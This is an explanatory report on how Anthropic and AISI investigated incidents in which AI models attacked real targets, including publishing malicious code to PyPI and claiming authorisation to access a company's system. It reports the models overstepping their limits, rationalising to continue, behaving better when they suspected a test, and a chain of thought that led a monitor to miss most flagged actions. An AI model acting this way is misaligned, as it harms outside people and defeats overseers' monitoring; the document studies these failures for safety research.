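| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

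Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so more proof made little difference to what it did. Its actions depended on whether it considered them authorised, and an investigator could not have established this from the original transcript alone.

The position of the added text also mattered. A reminder to stay within the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it came right before the model's next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns separated the two. The model never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

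Replays can also show whether an event was typical. In the original run, the internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the next ten actions many times, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If each block of ten actions had the same independent chance of ending the attack, the model would have stopped within 100 actions in 43% of runs. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If not, the attack might have continued indefinitely.

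When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, the model stopped every time. A neutral opening also raised the stopping rate, to 14%, so inserting any text may have had some effect. A replay therefore needs a control edit, just as an attribution needs a baseline.

Anthropic ran a similar removal test on one of its monitors, which uses a language model to check transcripts for dangerous behaviour after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident with the chain of thought included, and about 50% without it. Mythos 5's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

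All these results concern behaviour, so they don't show why training made the model respond this way. Most of the replays also began after the model had taken questionable steps, so the results may partly reflect a tendency to continue whatever is in the transcript.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may notice that a replay is a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of awareness, which bias the results in opposite directions. A model that concludes its targets are fake may attack more readily than it would in real work, while one that concludes someone is testing its alignment (whether it acts as intended and respects its limits) may behave better than usual.

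The second bias could make a newer model look safer than an older one when it isn't. Suppose both models attack in 60% of the runs they treat as ordinary work and never attack when they recognise an alignment test. If the older model recognises 2% of the tests and the newer one 90%, their measured attack rates are 59% and 6%, although they would behave the same in ordinary work.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI wrote 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour occurred beyond the original incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. This drop may be partly because the newer model suspected a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

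The first bias was worst for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of runs, it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9% of the replays, which makes its results easier to trust.

Anthropic also built a simulated version, with exercises the model could not solve within the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. These runs therefore can't show whether the model would have reached the same conclusion about a real system. The replays based on real transcripts are more informative on this point, because much of their evidence came from the real internet.

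AISI and Anthropic also found very different rates of misconduct in the newer models. For Opus 5, AISI's rate was 1% and Anthropic's was 31%. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and used its simulator to try to provoke misconduct. A rate from one set of replays is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would misbehave elsewhere.

### Questioning the model

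Investigators can also pause a transcript, insert a question and record the answer. Anthropic did this throughout the PyPI run. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world impact. By the time it published the package, almost none did, even though there was more evidence that the internet was real.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise this evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result to a fresh copy of the model without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had described 1% as signs of a real system and 72% as part of the simulation, and hadn't said which the rest were. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model commented unprompted. But a difference this large suggests that the context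 biased how the original model interpreted the results.

Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 why it thought the maintainer was simulated and sorted its answers into 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue, so AISI's researchers infer "motivated reasoning". Anthropic reached a similar view and calls it biased reasoning.

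However, the answers are not a reliable record of what the model believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when the question was framed as a private note that its operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it had no permission. AISI's findings also depended on wording. When AISI asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite answering yes. When it asked whether the maintainer was real, only three clearly showed this pattern.

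### Translating activations into text

Anthropic turned to activations to look for signs that a model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Its main tool was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which has two parts, both of them language models. The first receives the activations at one point in the text and describes them in a paragraph. The second sees only the paragraph and tries to reconstruct the activations. If h is the original list of activations and ĥ the reconstruction, training adjusts both parts to reduce the error

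‖h − ĥ‖²

A paragraph that leaves out important information should make the reconstruction worse, so the NLA can learn without anyone supplying correct descriptions.

But an NLA's text can contain false words even when the reconstruction is good. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 wrote about a simulated payment page, but the NLA's text called the page real. If the second part can reconstruct the activations equally well with or without the word "real", training doesn't penalise the first part for adding it. Anthropic warns that NLAs can confabulate, or produce plausible statements with no basis in the activations.

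As a check, Anthropic used a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of texts. Where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the lens detected words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The NLA's output suggested that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) for which Mythos 5 had written that it was simulated. Anthropic excluded cases where nearby text questioned the simulation, because the NLA might have repeated that text.

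Anthropic also searched the models' answers to questions for signs of rationalisation. It ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted a signal only if it appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three runs. For Mythos 5, 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) met this standard. Repeating the runs removes some random errors, but not errors that the NLA makes every time. An NLA text such as "building a justification for continuing" also may not be evidence of rationalisation, because it may just describe the answer, in which the model was arguing that it could continue.

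For the internal research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. However, at most 15 answers to this question were of that kind, so fewer than one would be expected to show the signal at the same rate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence unless it also drew on many answers to other questions.

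Anthropic considers the results from activations inconclusive on their own. Even if an NLA correctly finds that the activations contained information about a real payment page, that doesn't show that the information influenced the model's next action. None of the four methods in the September assessment changes the activations to test whether it did.

When the NLA and the template lens point to the same concept, Anthropic counts this as meaningful evidence that the activations contained that concept, but it finds both tools hard to interpret with confidence. It trusts the model's chain of thought and answers to questions more, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, even though both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly.

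### Where the explanations differ

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it finish the task, but they differ on how training might have produced this. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them complete a task, whether or not the evidence supported those conclusions. They call their own evidence indirect because they had no access to the training details.

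Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model generated text excusing reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Such episodes became less common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that the training directly encouraged biased reasoning. It found no single root cause.

It did find a likely contributor. The released version of Mythos 5 was trained without early tasks that are deliberately impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with these tasks, but released the one without them because employees found it more usable. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, the copy's average score for biased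 reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model scored 4.1. Because this experiment changed the training, it is better evidence about the origin of the behaviour than any replay. However, it covered only 12 simulated scenarios and didn't test whether the extra tasks would have prevented the incident.

The other disagreement is about why newer models behaved better. As XenoSpectrum reports, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the tests. The training experiment doesn't settle this, because the extra tasks could also have made the model better at recognising a test.

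Anthropic's replays of the PyPI transcript suggest that the newer models really did improve, since the replays showed them a record of the real internet. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it declined to proceed in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But the replays covered only one turn, and the newer models were continuing another model's work. On the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined.
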